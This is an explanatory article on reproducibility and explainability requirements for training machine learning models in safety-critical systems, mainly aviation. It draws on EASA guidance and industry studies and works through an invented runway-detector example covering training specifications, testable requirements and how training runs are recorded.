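# Explainability and Reproducibility Requirements for Training Machine Learning Models in Safety-Critical Systems

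## Training, reproduction and explanation: the basic ideas

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Manufacturers want to use such models in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Regulators and standards bodies have responded with requirements for how the models should be trained. The two most important documents are the training specification and the training record. The specification sets out, before training starts, the requirements for the data, model, learning algorithm, settings, environment and acceptance criteria. The record contains the information kept about an actual training run, including its inputs, settings, environment, logs and results.

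Requirements for training machine learning models in safety-critical systems usually include reproducibility and explainability, but each term has several meanings. A manufacturer can truthfully call a model reproducible in one sense without showing that it is reproducible in the sense the certifier intended. Knowing what happens during training helps to distinguish these meanings.

### How training produces a model

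*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstration system that finds and reads airport signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. A similar but much smaller system, with illustrative figures, is enough to show the steps. It takes a cropped colour picture of one sign, 32 by 32 pixels, and classifies it as a holding-position sign (do not cross without permission), a location sign or a direction sign.

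Engineers collect 10,000 pictures and label each one with the correct class. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. The engineers split the pictures into three sets. They adjust the model using only the 7,000 pictures in the training set, and use the 1,500 in the validation set to compare versions and choose settings. They don't use the last 1,500, the test set, until the end. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks that the test set of a safety-related application share no data points with the other two sets. It also warns that changing the data or settings after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set, in which case the engineers need a new one.

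Next comes the architecture, the fixed plan of the computation. Each picture is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Suppose the network has 16 intermediate units. Each unit multiplies all 3,072 numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. Each of three output units then computes a weighted sum of the 16 results, plus an offset, and a last step turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network has 49,219 adjustable weights, counting the offsets.

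At the start the weights are random and the answers useless. A loss function measures how wrong they are. For a classifier the usual choice is

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A p of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a p of 0.1 costs 2.30. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights so that the loss falls. In its simplest form it does this to every weight w:

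w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program averages the loss over a batch of pictures, takes a step, and moves on to the next batch. If each batch has 50 pictures, one pass through the training set takes 140 steps.

The learning rate, the batch size and the number of intermediate units are hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training, often by trying several values and comparing the results on the validation set. The seed is a separate setting, the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Training also needs a stopping rule, because a network that trains for too long begins to fit the quirks of its 7,000 pictures. A common rule is to stop when the validation loss has not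 improved for five passes and keep the weights that gave the lowest loss. The engineers then freeze the model, so its weights no longer change. EASA's 2024 paper excludes models that continue learning in service.

### Why learned weights break the chain of requirements

Suppose the cockpit is required to sound an alert when the aircraft passes a holding-position sign without clearance. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to the lines of code that do this, and can also start from any line and check which requirement it serves. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that this linking is used to check that the code fulfils every requirement and that no extraneous code is present. The second check matters because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody expects.

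The sign classifier passes this kind of review, but the certifier learns almost nothing from it. The code is a few dozen lines of multiplication and addition, all of it traceable. The information that distinguishes a holding-position sign from a direction sign is in the classifier's 49,219 weights. One weight might be −0.0138. No requirement calls for that value, and no engineer can say what would go wrong if it were −0.0140. There is also no obvious way to identify surplus weights.

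Neural networks also make it harder to measure how thorough testing is. For conventional software, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed. An unexecuted branch points to a missing test or to code without a purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron in a network takes some part in every answer, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore no longer shows that testing was thorough.

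The aerospace industry documented this problem early. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write its standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known by its subtitle as the Statement of Concerns. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of why the existing standards cannot be relied on for such systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee presented to the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarizes the gap in a few contrasts. Machine learning starts from data, whereas conventional engineering starts from knowledge. Nobody can directly understand the design inside a learned model, while conventional software is designed for people to read and audit. Unlike source code, the low-level design that training produces does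 not trace to functional requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Statement concluded that traditional methods are insufficient *on their own*, so they still have many uses around the model.

The replacement is late. The committee aimed to publish its new standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. The agency proposed a first set in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that it had yet to respond to the public comments.

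If the weights cannot express the requirements, the usual alternative is to express them in the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a learned component's training examples as its specification. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input, so safety rests on the assumption that the model behaves smoothly between the examples it has. Dmitriev and colleagues treat their picture sets as high-level software requirements. They wrote down which conditions the pictures must cover (three named airports, rain, snow, fog, four times of day, distances from 10 to 16 metres) and tagged the files so that a reviewer can trace each condition to its pictures and back.

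This repairs the upper part of the chain, but a training run still lies between the pictures and the weights, and no tag links the two. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, which is why the training itself is of interest.

The rigour a regulator demands depends on the assurance level, a grade based on how bad a component's failure would be. In aviation, level A is the strictest and D is the least strict that carries any objectives. The same algorithm can have different levels depending on its use. Dmitriev and colleagues put the Runway Sign Classifier at D when it assists a pilot who is also looking out of the window. It becomes C as a monitor that can trigger automatic braking, and B or A as part of a fully autonomous taxiing system. For now, learned components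 are not accepted at levels A and B in Europe. EASA's 2024 paper accepts supervised learning only at C and D, and the SAE and EUROCAE draft also goes no higher than C. Dmitriev and colleagues reached C with two dissimilar networks, each developed only to D, and a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. This approach looks doubtful under EASA's paper, which does not allow the level to be lowered for items inside a machine learning constituent.

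### What "reproducible" can mean

At least five different claims go by this name.

| Claim | What someone does again | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit reproduction | Repeats the training run | Every weight, exactly |
| Reproduction within tolerance | Repeats the training run | The model's measured behaviour, within stated limits |
| Independent confirmation | Has another team repeat the study, perhaps with its own data or code | The finding |
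| Repeatable output | Gives the same frozen model the same input | The output |
| Faithful copy | Moves the frozen model to other hardware | The outputs of the two versions, within stated limits |

A computer can check bit-for-bit reproduction quickly by comparing two files of weights. Achieving it is often hard, because small differences in hardware and software can change the arithmetic. Bit-for-bit reproduction also does not show that the model is good. If someone mislabelled 200 direction signs in the training data, repeating the training exactly will reproduce the resulting errors.

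The value of reproduction within tolerance depends on the limits chosen. Suppose two runs that differ only in their seed each misread 30 of the 1,500 test pictures. Both have an error rate of 2%, so both pass a limit on overall accuracy. But one model's errors may be scattered, while the other's may all be on holding-position signs in fog, where an error could put an aircraft on an active runway. A useful tolerance therefore has to specify the classes and conditions it covers.

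The idea of independent confirmation comes from science, where terminology is inconsistent. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the terminology and found the same terms used for different concepts. It recommends "reproducibility" for an independent researcher getting the same or reasonably similar results with the original data and set-up, "replicability" when the data or the set-up are new, and "repeatability" when researchers repeat their own work. All three terms describe experimental results, but a certifier has to approve a particular model. A finding such as "small networks can read airport signs at 16 metres" may hold up for ten teams even though the model in a particular aircraft is defective.

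Repeatable output is a separate property from repeatable training, though people often confuse them. EUROCAE's page for the joint committee describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", whereas Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of a trained model are neither random nor unpredictable. The two statements are compatible if the first is about training and the second about frozen models. Training the sign classifier twice with different seeds produces two different models. Once frozen, each model is fixed arithmetic that gives the same answer for the same picture every time, provided the hardware is deterministic (EASA notes that graphics processors can have non-deterministic pipelining).

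A faithful copy also involves no retraining. Models are usually trained on powerful computers but then have to run on less powerful ones in the aircraft. According to EASA, engineers remove the parts needed only for training, turn the weights into constants, convert the file to another format, and may also switch to simpler arithmetic. That last step can change the numbers. In a format that counts in steps of 1/256, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.125. Most pictures will get the same class as before, but one near the border between two classes may not. EASA therefore wants engineers to state in advance how much the outputs may change, and to run the test set again on the converted model.

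### Explaining a model and explaining an output

EASA defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. An explanation is then one instance of that information. The definition is deliberately relative, because the suitable detail and timing depend on who is asking and how long they can wait.

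It also does not specify what is being explained. A model-level explanation covers the whole model, including which features of a picture it relies on and where it becomes unreliable. For image networks, EASA mentions methods that display the patterns detected by parts of the network, or that construct the input that activates a part most strongly. An output-level explanation covers a single output. For instance, a saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced the classification of one picture.

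Suppose the sign classifier correctly identifies a holding-position sign, but for a bad reason: the saliency map highlights the grass below the sign instead of the red board. The National Academies report a real case in which a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. An accuracy test can miss this kind of shortcut when the test pictures contain the same correlation, and the National Academies want engineers to be able to see which parts of an image are responsible for a prediction. But a saliency map covers only one picture, so an engineer could inspect 200 of them and still miss a shortcut that the classifier uses only at dusk.

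Either kind of explanation can be post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after training. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose own structure people can follow.

Developers have the widest needs. They use model-level explanations to find shortcuts and weak spots, and output-level explanations to trace individual errors. Exact repetition of training also lets them change one setting and know that nothing else changed. A certifier needs to know that the model in the aircraft is a faithful copy of the one that passed the tests. If part of the safety argument rests on the training process, the certifier also needs reproduction within tolerance, meaning evidence that the process reliably produces acceptable models.

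EASA groups accident investigators with developers and certifiers as people who want detail about a model's inner workings. Investigators have quite different needs for reproduction, though, because they must find out why a specific model gave a specific output for an image shortly before a crash. A retrained model doesn't help, even one well within tolerance, because it might classify that image correctly. Investigators need the original frozen weights, a repeatable output, and a recording of the model's inputs and outputs, which EASA wants stored in crash-resistant memory for airborne systems. They then use the training records to find out how the fault got into the weights.

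The pilot or air traffic controller who operates the system needs an explanation of its output that is short enough to use and arrives early enough to act on. EASA observes that details of the model's internals may be very useful to a developer but mean nothing to an end user.

These needs pull in different directions, and there are four main views on what regulators should demand:

- The manufacturer should specify and control the training process, so that its engineers find and correct errors along the way.
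- The frozen model is what goes into service, so evidence about that model should decide, whatever the process behind it.
- Training should be exactly repeatable, so that an outsider can check that a given model really came from the stated data and code.
- Where lives are at stake, manufacturers should use models that people can read, and not rely on explanations added afterwards.

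## What a training specification has to state

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA lists what applicants, the companies seeking its approval, should settle before formal training begins. The list, Objective LM-02, has eleven entries: the model family and model selection, the learning algorithm, the model's explainability capabilities, the activation functions, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, limits on bias and variance, limits on robustness and stability, the training hardware and software, the initialisation of the weights, the hyperparameters, and the expected performance on the training, validation and test sets.

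EASA lists the headings and leaves the values to the applicant, whose planning documents must describe how it selected and validated those values. The list is open-ended ("including but not limited to") and may change. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the paper for comment until August. It would extend the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

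A company could complete all eleven entries and still be unable to repeat its own training run exactly, because the list omits the order of the training images and the number of processors. It covers model selection but includes no rule for choosing among finished runs of the selected model.

Consider a small network, with invented figures throughout, that tells the pilot of a light aircraft whether a runway is in view of the forward camera. Its safety requirement is a miss rate of at most 1.5%, where

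miss rate = runway pictures in which the network reports no runway ÷ all runway pictures

### The task and the data

The 1.5% means little until someone defines "a runway in view", including whether a runway counts if cloud hides one edge or if it is only four pixels wide. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) find the same problem with "pedestrian", which they call inherently unspecifiable, in their literature survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. Without a written definition, the people labelling the pictures use their own, which change over time. The survey cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their earlier labels. Runways are probably easier to label than web pages, but if even 2% of the labels were wrong, the labelling error would be larger than the 1.5%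 that engineers are trying to measure.

The operational design domain defines the conditions in which the 1.5% limit applies. Without it, a team could collect all its pictures on clear summer days and meet the limit, and nobody could say whether the detector was also supposed to work in haze. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes this definition central but gives developers no further guidance on writing it, and they propose their own method.

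The specification also has to state requirements for the data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins take four criteria from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021): relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the runway detector, relevant pictures come from the same type of camera as the aircraft's, and a complete set covers all the light and weather in the operational design domain. Accuracy means that the labels are correct. Balance matters because, if only one training picture in fifty shows a runway, a network that never reports one is right on 98% of the pictures.

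The rule for splitting the data also has to be precise. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures during one approach. If a team splits neighbouring pictures between the training and test sets, the test will partly measure how well the detector memorised its training pictures, even if no picture appears in both sets. The detector's specification therefore requires all pictures from one flight to be in the same set.

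### The model and the learning algorithm

The *model family* is the general type of model, here a convolutional network, which slides small patterns of weights across the picture and records how strongly each pattern matches at each place. If the specification does not name the family, engineers can switch to a much larger network after a disappointing result, and their earlier evidence about errors and stability no longer applies. EASA's entry also covers model selection, so the specification should state the selection rule. The runway team compares three network sizes and takes the smallest that meets the limits.

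For the *learning algorithm*, a name is not enough. The detector uses gradient descent with momentum, in which part of each step carries over into the next. Engineers use two versions of this rule. With g for the slope of the loss, η for the learning rate and v for the accumulated movement, they are:

Version A: v ← 0.9v + g, then w ← w − ηv

Version B: v ← 0.9v + ηg, then w ← w − v

The two versions give identical steps while η stays constant. Suppose g has been 1 for a long time and η drops from 0.01 to 0.001. In version A, the step shrinks at once from 0.1 to 0.01. In version B, it first shrinks only to 0.091, because v still contains past gradients multiplied by the old learning rate. Two teams that both wrote "momentum 0.9" would therefore train different models if one used version A and the other used version B.

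*Activation functions* determine what each unit does with its weighted sum. Without them, a stack of layers can compute only what a single layer could. The choice of function also affects the move to aircraft hardware, because functions that use exponentials rely on approximations that can differ between processors, whereas replacing negative sums with zero takes one comparison.

The *loss function* needs a stated link to the safety requirement, because the usual loss treats a missed runway and a false report as equally bad. Let r be the probability the network gives to "runway in view". The detector's loss counts runway pictures five times as heavily:

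L = −5 ln r if a runway is in view, and L = −ln(1 − r) if not

If the true probability of a runway given the picture is q, the average loss for an output r is −5q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 5q/(1 + 4q). The detector reports a runway when r reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 1/6. With equal weights, the threshold would be q = 1/2. The weighting therefore reduces misses but adds false reports, so the specification must limit false reports too. Otherwise a network that always reports a runway would pass with a miss rate of zero.

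*Bias* is the error that remains even on the training data, and *variance* is how much the result depends on which pictures happened to be in the training set. A network that misses 4% of the runways in its training pictures has too much bias, and more pictures of the same kind are unlikely to help. One that misses 0.1% in training and 4% on new pictures has too much variance, and more pictures may well help. If the specification doesn't set limits for both in advance, the team can decide that whatever results it gets are acceptable.

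*Robustness and stability* concern what happens when the input changes a little, for example because the camera vibrates. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition of robustness, so requiring "robustness" alone doesn't commit a manufacturer to anything. The specification has to name each disturbance, its strength and the permitted effect. EASA wants the strength to represent the operational design domain. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also describe a proposal from work on cars that a network should recognise an object under any distortion if a human driver still can. The runway team adapts this by asking pilots how much blur they can see through.

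The *initialisation* entry specifies how the starting weights are chosen. If every weight in a layer starts with the same value, all the layer's patterns receive the same corrections and stay identical, so 32 patterns are no more useful than one. Very large starting values can make the loss diverge. A common remedy is to draw each weight at random with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the unit.

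A training specification has to state the *training environment*, because a software update can change a default that nobody wrote down. It also has to state the *hyperparameters*. If it omits the batch size, for example, whoever repeats the run has to guess it.

*Expected performance* has to state how many misses the test allows, as well as the 1.5% limit on the miss rate. The detector's test set has 4,000 runway pictures, so 1.5% is 60 misses, but a detector with a true miss rate of 1.6% would still have 60 misses or fewer about a third of the time. The specification therefore allows at most 44 misses (1.1%), which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 1.4%. The separate limits for the training and validation sets help engineers locate a problem when the detector does badly on the test.

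Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work showing that high or low recall (100% minus the miss rate) does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. They are more sceptical than SAE International and EUROCAE, which describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Their doubt is justified for the runway detector, because an overall miss rate does not distinguish between missing a runway in a single picture, which loses the pilot a fraction of a second, and missing it in thirty consecutive pictures, which leaves the pilot with no help at all. The specification therefore adds limits for each light and weather condition and for the number of consecutive misses.

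### What exact repetition needs

Some of the remaining details could go under EASA's "training environment" or "hyper-parameters", but an applicant who reads those headings narrowly will leave them out. Recording tools can capture many of these details during a run, but the specification still has to fix them beforehand, because recording them does not keep them the same from one run to the next.

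A training specification first has to state the *dataset version*, because correcting a single label changes one training step and every step after it. A checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the files, reveals such a change, which a folder name would not. The specification also has to state the *order* of the pictures, which determines which ones share a batch. The order can change by accident because two computers may list the same folder differently, and shuffling those lists with the same seed then gives different results.

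*Preprocessing* prepares each picture for the network, for example by shrinking it. Software packages do not all shrink pictures the same way, and if the training software and the aircraft software shrink them differently, the model receives pictures in service that differ slightly from its training pictures. EASA asks applicants to show that each operation between the source data and the finished dataset is reproducible. *Augmentation* adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as brighter or mirrored ones. Without limits on augmentation, engineers may train the model on scenes that cannot occur in service, or miss ones that do.

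The specification needs to state every seed. Weight initialization, shuffling and augmentation all use random numbers, and each may have a separate generator, so a line such as "seed = 1" may set only one of them.

*Numerical precision* and the *number and layout of processors* matter because computers round. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real training keeps more digits, but it also adds far more numbers. Four processors that each handle a quarter of a batch add these numbers in a different order from one processor handling the whole batch, so the weights from the two setups can gradually diverge.

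The last three entries limit human choice. Without a *stopping rule*, an engineer watches the curve and stops when it looks good, which nobody can repeat. Without a *search budget*, a team can try 500 combinations of hyperparameters and end up with one that suits the quirks of the validation set. The *rule for choosing among finished runs* protects the test. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1.5% has about a 2% chance of getting 44 misses or fewer by luck. If a team tests twenty such detectors and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes rises to nearly a third. (That assumes their errors are independent. Models trained on the same data share many errors, so the real figure would be lower.)

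The runway detector's specification could look like this:

| Entry | Requirement (invented figures) | On the LM-02 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Miss rate of at most 1.5% | No |
| Operational design domain | Daylight; visibility of at least 5 km; paved runways at least 30 m wide, 0.5 to 3 km away | No |
| "Runway in view" | The whole near end of the runway is inside the picture and at least 6 pixels wide; two people label each picture and a third settles disagreements | No |
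| Dataset version | Version 3.2, with checksum: 28,000 training, 4,000 validation and 8,000 test pictures; half of each set show a runway; no flight in more than one set; one test picture per flight | No |
| Order | Sort by file name, then shuffle before every pass | No |
| Preprocessing | Convert to grey; shrink from 1,024 × 1,024 to 256 × 256 by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | No |
| Augmentation | Change brightness at random by up to 20%; mirror half the pictures | No |
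| Model family | Convolutional network: five layers with 8, 16, 32, 32 and 32 patterns, an averaging step and one output; 24,417 weights | Yes |
| Explainability capability | The score before the final conversion to a probability is the average of 64 regional scores, plus an offset | Yes |
| Activation functions | Negative totals become zero; a logistic function turns the final score into a probability | Yes |
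| Learning algorithm | Gradient descent with momentum 0.9, version A | Yes |
| Loss | Runway pictures count five times | Yes |
| Bias and variance | Over ten resampled training sets, a mean training miss rate of at most 0.8%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points | Yes |
| Robustness and stability | At most 1% of answers change under a 20% brightness change, or under the strongest blur through which pilots still see the runway | Yes |
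| Hardware and software | One named model of graphics processor; fixed versions of all software | Yes |
| Precision | 32-bit numbers; only operations that always add in the same order | No |
| Processor layout | One graphics processor; four processes that load pictures | No |
| Initialisation | Random weights with standard deviation √(2/n); offsets start at zero | Yes |
| Seeds | Run k uses k for the weights, 1,000 + k for shuffling and 2,000 + k for augmentation | No |
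| Hyperparameters | Batches of 100; learning rate 0.01, then 0.001 after 20 passes | Yes |
| Search budget | At most 40 combinations, compared on the validation set before the final runs | No |
| Stopping rule | Stop after five passes without a lower validation loss, or after 60 passes; keep the weights with the lowest loss | No |
| Choice of run | Ten final runs; among those with at most 5% false reports, take the lowest validation miss rate, and in a tie the lower run number | No |
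| Expected performance | Miss rate of at most 0.8% in training and 1.0% in validation; at most 44 misses in the test; at most 3% missed in each of six light and weather conditions; at most 5% false reports; no unbroken run of misses over one second in 200 recorded approaches | Yes |

### Turning "explainable" and "reproducible" into tests

The requirement "The model shall be explainable" is too vague, because a manufacturer could meet it with a single saliency map and a certifier could reject any amount of evidence under it. EASA's principle that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context" is reasonable, but an engineer cannot test against it. "Training shall be reproducible" is also too vague, since it could mean identical weights or only similar accuracy.

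A testable explainability or reproducibility requirement has five parts: the audience that will use the evidence, the object the evidence concerns, the method that produces it, a measure, and a threshold.

| Part | Explainability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Developers and the certifier's reviewers | An assessor from outside the development team |
| Object | 500 correct runway reports, drawn at random from the test results | The training process |
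| Method | A map of the 64 regional scores for each picture | Ten training runs that follow the specification and differ only in their seeds |
| Measure | The share of the positive score that falls in regions touching the runway | The miss rate on the test set, overall and in each of the six conditions |
| Threshold | At least 70%, in at least 475 of the 500 pictures | At most 1.5% overall and 3% in each condition, in every run |

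The explainability requirement could then read: "In at least 475 of 500 randomly drawn correct reports, regions touching the runway shall contribute at least 70% of the positive score." Engineers can read off each region's contribution because the network computes its final score by averaging 64 regional scores. With a different last layer, they might have needed an approximate method, which is a good reason for EASA to put explainability capabilities among the matters to settle before training. The map is still coarse because each regional score depends on a patch of up to 63 by 63 pixels, so some of the "runway" score may come from the grass beside it.

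The other four parts depend on the audience, since developers mostly need to understand the whole model, while end users mostly need to understand individual decisions, according to the University of York's *Interpretability requirements*. The runway test uses explanations of single outputs, but developers can learn something about the model's general behavior from 500 of them together. A pilot has no use for such a statistic, so the pilot's requirement might concern an outline drawn on the display, measured by how often pilots in a simulator notice within two seconds that the outline is in the wrong place.

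The 70% threshold is the weakest part of the requirement. The limit on misses comes from a safety requirement, but the 70% figure doesn't follow from anything about flying an aircraft. The team could justify a figure by deliberately training some networks to rely on the grass, measuring their scores, and setting the threshold between those scores and the scores of sound networks.

The corresponding sentence for reproducibility is "Ten runs that differ only in their seeds shall each miss at most 1.5% of the test runways, and at most 3% in any listed condition." The assessor tests the other nine models only after the team has chosen one and tested it, so the results cannot influence the choice. Working out how much variation the 1.5% ceiling allows requires a separate calculation. If the certifier wants bit-for-bit reproduction instead, the object is one particular run, the method is to repeat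 it with the same seeds on the stated hardware, the measure is the checksum of the weights file, and the threshold is that the two checksums match.

### Why these requirements are hard to write

The runway table is tidier than most real specifications. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems. Eight came from five companies, in fields such as cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The paper groups the difficulties they described into 17 themes.

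Many of these concerned data. Four interviewees said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers suggest that teams may rely on undocumented "grown habits". Six said they had no requirements for the variety of the data and no criterion for when a dataset was complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?"

Suppose 2% of the runway detector's flights take place in low sun. A test set of 4,000 runway pictures that mirrors real flights would then have only 80 in low sun. If the detector missed two of them, its measured miss rate in low sun would be 2.5%, within the 3% limit, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The team can add more low-sun pictures, but then the overall miss rate no longer reflects normal flights. The team would have to report a miss rate for each condition and an overall rate weighted by how common the conditions are.

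Heyn and colleagues also found that the design domain can depend on the available data, although engineers are supposed to decide first where the system must work and then collect pictures to match. Five interviewees said that their companies' safety standards gave unsuitable guidance for machine learning. One said that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets acceptable fault rates for hardware but covers only process for software.

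Some obstacles are commercial. One interviewee said a model was a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". A car maker in that position cannot check many of the entries in a training specification, however well its engineers understand them.

The study is small, and the researchers chose participants for variety, so it is better evidence of which kinds of difficulty exist than of how common they are. None of the five companies was in aviation. Still, the study observed that engineers discover which data they need by training models and looking at the results. A team can't deduce from a 1.5% miss rate that runway pictures should count five times in the loss, so it tries several weights and keeps one that works. In a training specification, "before training" therefore has to mean before the final, formal runs, and the earlier experiments have to be on record as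 the reason for the values.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins find the same gap in the research literature. They judge that AMLAS helps engineers identify what they need to demonstrate but lacks detailed methods for writing the requirements. They found few concrete solutions for tracing a requirement to a learned model. One proposal is to replace conventional low-level requirements with the training dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration, which would give a training specification a formal place in the chain of requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins want more detail before they judge whether this would work. They favour adding satisfaction arguments, which are written reasons why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher one. An honest satisfaction argument for the loss weight of five would be a table of experiments.

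They found only one framework that gives engineers something to check a dataset's completeness against. It searches a field's documents for relevant concepts and their variations, then checks which occur in the data. For runway images, the search might turn up snow-covered surfaces or the crosses painted on closed runways, which the team may not have thought to photograph.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that a full specification is impractical and that engineers should specify what they can and use monitoring in service to help cover the rest. A monitor for the runway detector could compare the detector's output with the aircraft's position on a map and warn the pilot when the two don't match. But a monitor needs requirements too, and five of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had trouble defining metrics for one. Another interviewee objected to relying on the monitor alone, saying that safety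 should come from the monitor and the model together.

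## How training runs are recorded

A training run can depart from its specification, for example because an engineer started it with an old copy of the code or a power cut interrupted it. The training record has to show such departures. No single tool captures everything, so engineers combine several. Suppose the runway team has finished its ten final runs and, following its selection rule, has chosen run 7 for the aircraft. (The figures are again invented.)

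### Code, data and software

Engineers usually keep training code in Git, a version control system that stores each version they commit and gives it an identifier. If a run's record includes that identifier, anyone with access to the repository can retrieve the code. The usual gap is an uncommitted change. If an engineer edits a line, starts the run without committing the edit and later undoes it, the record points to code that differs from what the run used. Git doesn't store commands typed by hand either. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, plan to have their recording library save both the code differences and the commands. A simpler remedy for uncommitted changes is a training script that stops with an error if it finds any.

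Git handles 40,000 pictures poorly, so teams store the pictures elsewhere and record their hashes. A hash is the kind of checksum the specification uses to identify the dataset. SHA-256, a common method, produces hashes 64 characters long, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The runway team lists the hashes of all its picture and label files, then hashes the list to get one hash for the whole dataset. Tools such as DVC automate this by placing a small file containing the hash in Git, next to the code that used the data.

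A hash identifies the data but can't restore the pictures if someone deletes them. It also doesn't show how the data was prepared. Padovani and colleagues point out that engineers often prepare data through ad hoc, repeated transformations and lose track of them. The runway team therefore needs to save the scripts that shrink the pictures and convert them to grey, and hash the dataset before and after running them.

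A *lock file* lists the exact version of every software package, including those that other packages require. Without one, the same installation command may install different versions a month later. A *container image* packs the training program, its packages and the system libraries together so that they can run on another machine. The record should identify the image by its hash, because someone can give a newer image the same name. The image doesn't include the host machine's graphics driver or processor, so the record has to list them separately.

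Small omissions from a record can prevent others from reproducing a file exactly. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined popular language models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The models were quantised, meaning that their weights had been rounded to coarser numbers. None of the 198 repositories recorded the full environment in which the publisher made the file, and the file format has no field for it. Four repositories disclosed their other inputs, but none of their main quantised files could be reproduced exactly from the published information. One missing detail was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. The other was how the publisher had treated individual parts of some models. With both supplied, seven of eight files matched on one common type of processor.

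These were conversions of finished models, and a conversion is a much shorter computation than training. But the runway detector is also converted before installation, so its record needs the same details.

### Settings, results and checkpoints

An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, collects information while the training program runs. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) divides this information into parameters, which the program logs once; metrics, which change during the run; and artefacts, which are files. For run 7, the batch size is a parameter, the validation loss is a metric and the weights file is an artefact. The tracker plots the metrics as curves, so an engineer can see that the loss jumped at pass 12.

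A tracker records only what the program sends it. If the runway program logs a learning rate of 0.01 at the start and lowers it to 0.001 after 20 passes, the logged parameter is wrong for the rest of the run, so the program should also log the rate as a metric. Engineers can also forget to log default values they never set. Padovani and colleagues add that most trackers use proprietary formats, which makes records difficult to share or combine. This is more serious for aircraft than for most software because an investigator may need the record twenty years later.

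During training, the program also saves *checkpoints*, copies of its state from which it can resume after an interruption. A checkpoint with only the weights is enough to use the model, but not to resume the run as though it had never been interrupted.

Suppose a power cut stops run 7 just after it has saved a checkpoint halfway through pass 18, at step 140 of 280. To resume the run correctly, the checkpoint needs the optimiser's state, which includes the accumulated movement v. If the slope has been 1 for a long time, v is 10 and each step is 0.1. Restarting with v at zero makes the first step 0.01, and it takes 22 steps to reach 90% of the old size. The checkpoint also needs the state of each random number generator. Otherwise the program starts again from the original seed and repeats the shuffles of the earliest passes. Without the position of the data loader, the part of the program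 that fetches the pictures, the program begins pass 18 again and trains on 14,000 pictures twice. The checkpoint also needs the lowest validation loss so far and the number of passes since then, because the stopping rule uses both.

With any of these omissions, the run would no longer follow its specification, but the recorded seeds and settings would still look normal. The resulting model would not necessarily be bad.

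### Provenance graphs

Hashes, logs and checkpoints are separate records, and the usual standard for linking them is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three main building blocks. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* uses existing entities and generates new ones. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The links have names such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy", and they point from later things to earlier ones.

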